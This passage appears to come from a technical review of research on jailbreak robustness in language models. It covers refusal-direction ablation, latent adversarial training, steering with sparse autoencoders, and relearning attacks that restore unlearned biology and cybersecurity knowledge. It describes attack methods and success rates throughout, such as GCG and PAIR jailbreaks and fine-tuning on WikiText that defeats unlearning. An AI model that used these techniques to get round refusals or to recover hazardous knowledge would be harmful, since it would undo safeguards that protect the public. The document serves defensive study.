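When each model's own refusal direction was removed, the one with latent adversarial training refused least. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more vulnerable to this attack than the original. But the two models differ by 18 requests out of 520, or 3.5 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 4.7 points. The 95 per cent intervals for their refusal rates, 13.7 to 20.1 and 16.9 to 23.9, overlap. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each kind of training is represented by a single model. The gap between latent adversarial training and embedding-space training is too large for sampling error to explain.

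The other columns suggest that even this larger gap is misleading. The model trained in embedding space still refused 38.1 per cent of requests without its own direction, but only 13.7 per cent without the direction from the latent-trained model. It therefore depended heavily on a single direction, and the difference in its own average activations was a poor estimate of that direction. Testing a model only with its own direction can make it look safer than it is.

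When the same direction was removed from all three models, the latent-trained model refused most often, although its lead over embedding-space training was only 1.7 or 3.3 points. The latent-trained model's own direction was also the most damaging one to remove from every model. So latent adversarial training seems to have made the model depend slightly less on the direction, while making the direction easier to find.

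Latent adversarial training doesn't seem to have moved the refusal direction far. A direction from one version of the model worked on the other two, and the same layer was the most vulnerable in all three. It is less clear why the direction became easier to find. A larger difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests would explain it, but the two kinds of request looked less separate after the training when the researchers plotted the activations along their first two principal components. Such a plot can miss a separation along another direction.

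These results come from one small model and untargeted attacks at one layer. The targeted version seems to help only a little more, judging by Yu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B results described earlier.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

If a model depends too much on one direction, one remedy is to take that direction away during training. Yu and colleagues call this refusal feature adversarial training. They start from the claim that ordinary jailbreaks already work by weakening the refusal direction.

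In tests on three models, four kinds of jailbreak changed the activations of harmful requests. Outside the earliest layers, the average change pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would predict. Resetting the activations of successful jailbreak prompts along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests made the attacks far less successful. The edit had little effect on ordinary conversation, where Llama-3-8B's score on the MT-Bench test went from 7.24 to 7.07, so it wasn't simply making the model refuse everything. Restoring the direction can therefore block these attacks, but the attacks may also have changed something else that mattered.

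The training works as follows:

1. Every four updates, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute the difference in means, r, at each layer.
2. For half of the updates, chosen at random, remove r from the activations of the harmful requests in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. Train the model to refuse anyway.
3. For the other half, train it to refuse without any edit.
4. In every update, also train it to answer harmless requests helpfully, again without an edit.

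If p is the probability of removing the direction, the loss is

p · L(refusal, r removed) + (1 − p) · L(refusal, unedited) + L(helpful answer, unedited)

with p = 0.5. The finished model runs without any edit. The method needs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and the two sets don't have to be matched.

Computing r takes a few extra forward passes. For each forward and backward pass in ordinary fine-tuning, the training uses an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, while latent adversarial training uses 11 of each.

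The results for Llama-3-8B appeared earlier. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer in the other two models. Refusal training used the same requests and answers but never removed the direction.

| Attack | Mistral-7B: original | Refusal training | Direction removed in training | Gemma-7B: original | Refusal training | Direction removed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
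| GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Refusal training with the same data did much worse, so most of the improvement came from removing the direction. The protection didn't come from refusing everything. Mistral still answered 88.4 per cent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the same as after refusal training and slightly below the original model's 92.4. Gemma's rate barely changed.

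Embedding-space training gave almost as much protection against GCG, which succeeded 19.9 per cent of the time on Mistral and 14.9 per cent on Gemma. But removing the refusal direction still worked 67.2 per cent of the time on Mistral and 64.4 per cent on Gemma. As in Llama-2, a model can resist attacks through its prompt while most of its refusals still depend on one direction.

Yu and colleagues' test of their claim about the worst possible perturbation uses few random vectors, and as defined it also seems to measure the opposite of what they intend. The test adds the refusal direction, which should make refusal more likely. Its safety score is the log-probability of refusing divided by the log-probability of complying. Both numbers are negative, so the score falls as refusal becomes more likely. Under this definition, a top rank would mean that the vector is unusually good at causing refusal.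 This may only be an error in the write-up. The defence's results don't depend on the claim, since a perturbation can be useful for training without being the worst one.

With the direction projected out, the original Llama-3 often opened in a friendly tone and then complied. The trained model sometimes opened the same way but then refused. The direction apparently still influenced the opening after training, but the decision to comply had come to depend on something else, which could be many directions or just one or two others. Removing several directions at once would help to settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

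Some GCG prompts still jailbroke the trained model, which gave the harmful answer in Italian or slang. The requests used to compute r were in ordinary English, so r may describe harmfulness poorly in other kinds of language. Yu and colleagues suggest computing r from more varied requests.

### One fixed vector against retraining

Steering is another way to test how much a single direction can do. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues compared steering with latent adversarial training, using four models and twelve jailbreaks.

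Their steering method pairs a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. These are close to counterfactual pairs, since only the text around the request changes. The method compares sparse autoencoder features on the words that the two prompts share, and keeps the features that change consistently across pairs. While the model runs, it shifts these features back towards their values without the jailbreak. For a given choice of features and strength, this edit is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the activations.

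The first number in each table cell is safety, 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. The second is utility, the average of scores for knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. In the limited setting, none of those three scores may fall by more than ten points.

| Model | Original | Latent adversarial training | Steering, limited | Steering, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
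| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

A fixed vector can block nearly all of these jailbreaks, but only at a strength that ruins the model. Latent adversarial training beat limited steering on both safety and utility on Qwen, and it kept far more utility on Gemma-2-9B at about the same level of safety. The paper states that steering matched the safety of latent adversarial training on Llama with markedly better utility. The figures for the strongest setting don't support this, since latent adversarial training was slightly ahead on both measures. Intermediate steering strengths may give a better balance at somewhat lower safety.

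The comparison is approximate because latent adversarial training had about twice as much training data and a single operating point, whereas the researchers could adjust the steering strength afterwards.

The training also weakened instruction following, which makes its successes harder to interpret. The instruction-following score fell from 84.5 to 17.4 on Llama and from 81.1 to 25.7 on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen it fell by less than four points, but the safety score reached only 79.5. Many jailbreaks are elaborate instructions, such as to play a character or continue a list, so a model that no longer follows instructions would resist them whether or not it had lost anything specific to harmful behaviour. The high safety scores on Llama and Gemma-2-9B are therefore weak evidence that the training removed a particular mechanism.

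The sparse features offer some support for the claim that jailbreaks suppress a signal. In Llama, all 25 top-ranked features were weaker inside a jailbreak prompt than in the plain request, and most didn't fire at all. This resembles what Yu and colleagues found with the refusal direction. However, the automatic descriptions of these features mention things like musicians and web links, and only a few are obviously related to harm. Effective steering usually took tens or hundreds of features, so although the final edit is a single vector, it needn't correspond to a single concept.

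### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

Relearning is a more direct test of removal. If a model has lost some knowledge, a little retraining shouldn't bring back facts that the retraining data doesn't contain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes making a model forget a set of facts, retraining it on some of them, and testing it on the rest. It cites earlier work in which models recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

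The relearning experiment of Sheshadri and colleagues was a similar test. They applied two existing unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, each with and without latent adversarial training. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to dangerous documents, while also training it on ordinary text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the activations that dangerous text produces at one layer, moving them all towards the same random vector.

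Retraining on two documents closed more than half of the gap to the original model on average, though less of it with latent adversarial training than without. Two documents can't contain the answers to most of the 1,000 test questions, so the model must still have had much of the knowledge before retraining.

The table gives two of the comparisons behind this average. The original model scored 62.5 per cent in biology and 43.2 per cent in cybersecurity, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

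| Method and subject | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| The same with latent adversarial training | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| The same with latent adversarial training | 24.4% | 31.0% |

In biology, relearning added 25.6 points without latent adversarial training and 28.5 with it. In cybersecurity, it added 6.6 points either way. Relearning closed a smaller share of the gap with latent adversarial training because the gap was wider to begin with. The lower final scores are still an improvement, but they suggest that the training suppressed the knowledge more strongly at first rather than making it harder to bring back.

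### Later tests of durability

A larger test, reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found no advantage for latent adversarial training. The test covered eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, which originally answered 70 per cent of the biology questions correctly. Three of the researchers had also worked on the experiments with Zephyr. RMU lowered the score to 26 per cent, and the most effective attack on the model's weights or activations raised it to 57. With latent adversarial training, the score fell only to 32 per cent and rose to 64. The attack therefore recovered about the same number of points in both cases (31 and 32).

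The two versions may not have been equally well tuned, since Che and colleagues picked the best of eight checkpoints for each method, and the checkpoint with latent adversarial training had forgotten less. But the result doesn't repeat the advantage found in Zephyr. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. A single update was enough to raise the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted well, holding the score to 36 per cent, but the resulting model often didn't write fluently.

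Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text can bring back knowledge that earlier training was meant to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined latent adversarial training with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on dangerous text are at right angles to the original ones. This is meant to scramble everything the activations represent linearly about such text. Circuit breaking performed about equally well with and without latent adversarial training, although the combination tended to resist some text-based attacks better. Both versions quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not specifically about biological threats. These articles couldn't have restored the knowledge if training had removed it.

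Other unlearning methods have mostly failed in the same way. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of the lost performance in biology returned within 200 steps of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on WikiText alone fully restored the scores of the older methods. One exception is a method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). After further fine-tuning, a model trained to forget facts on five topics answered 3 per cent of the questions about them, compared with 23 per cent for RMU. When the researchers retrained it on two of the topics, its score on the other three rose to 5 per cent after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000. This recovery was much slower than in the other studies, but the test covered only a small set of facts.

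The best baseline for how fast a model relearns unlearned material is how fast a model that never saw the material learns it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison with the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within ten steps, while a model designed from the start to allow unlearning relearned the books at the same rate as a model retrained without them.

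O'Brien and colleagues provide such a comparison for latent adversarial training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents on dangerous biology. The stronger filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. Fine-tuning on WikiText didn't improve these models' answers about biological threats, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models given circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, were far less resistant to fine-tuning.

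Filtering is a weaker defence than circuit breaking when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could read the passage and answer correctly, whereas models with circuit breaking usually failed to. So training a model to suppress a subject can stop it from using information that a model merely ignorant of the subject could use. Combining the two defences covered both cases, but fine-tuning the models and then supplying the passage defeated every defence the researchers tried.
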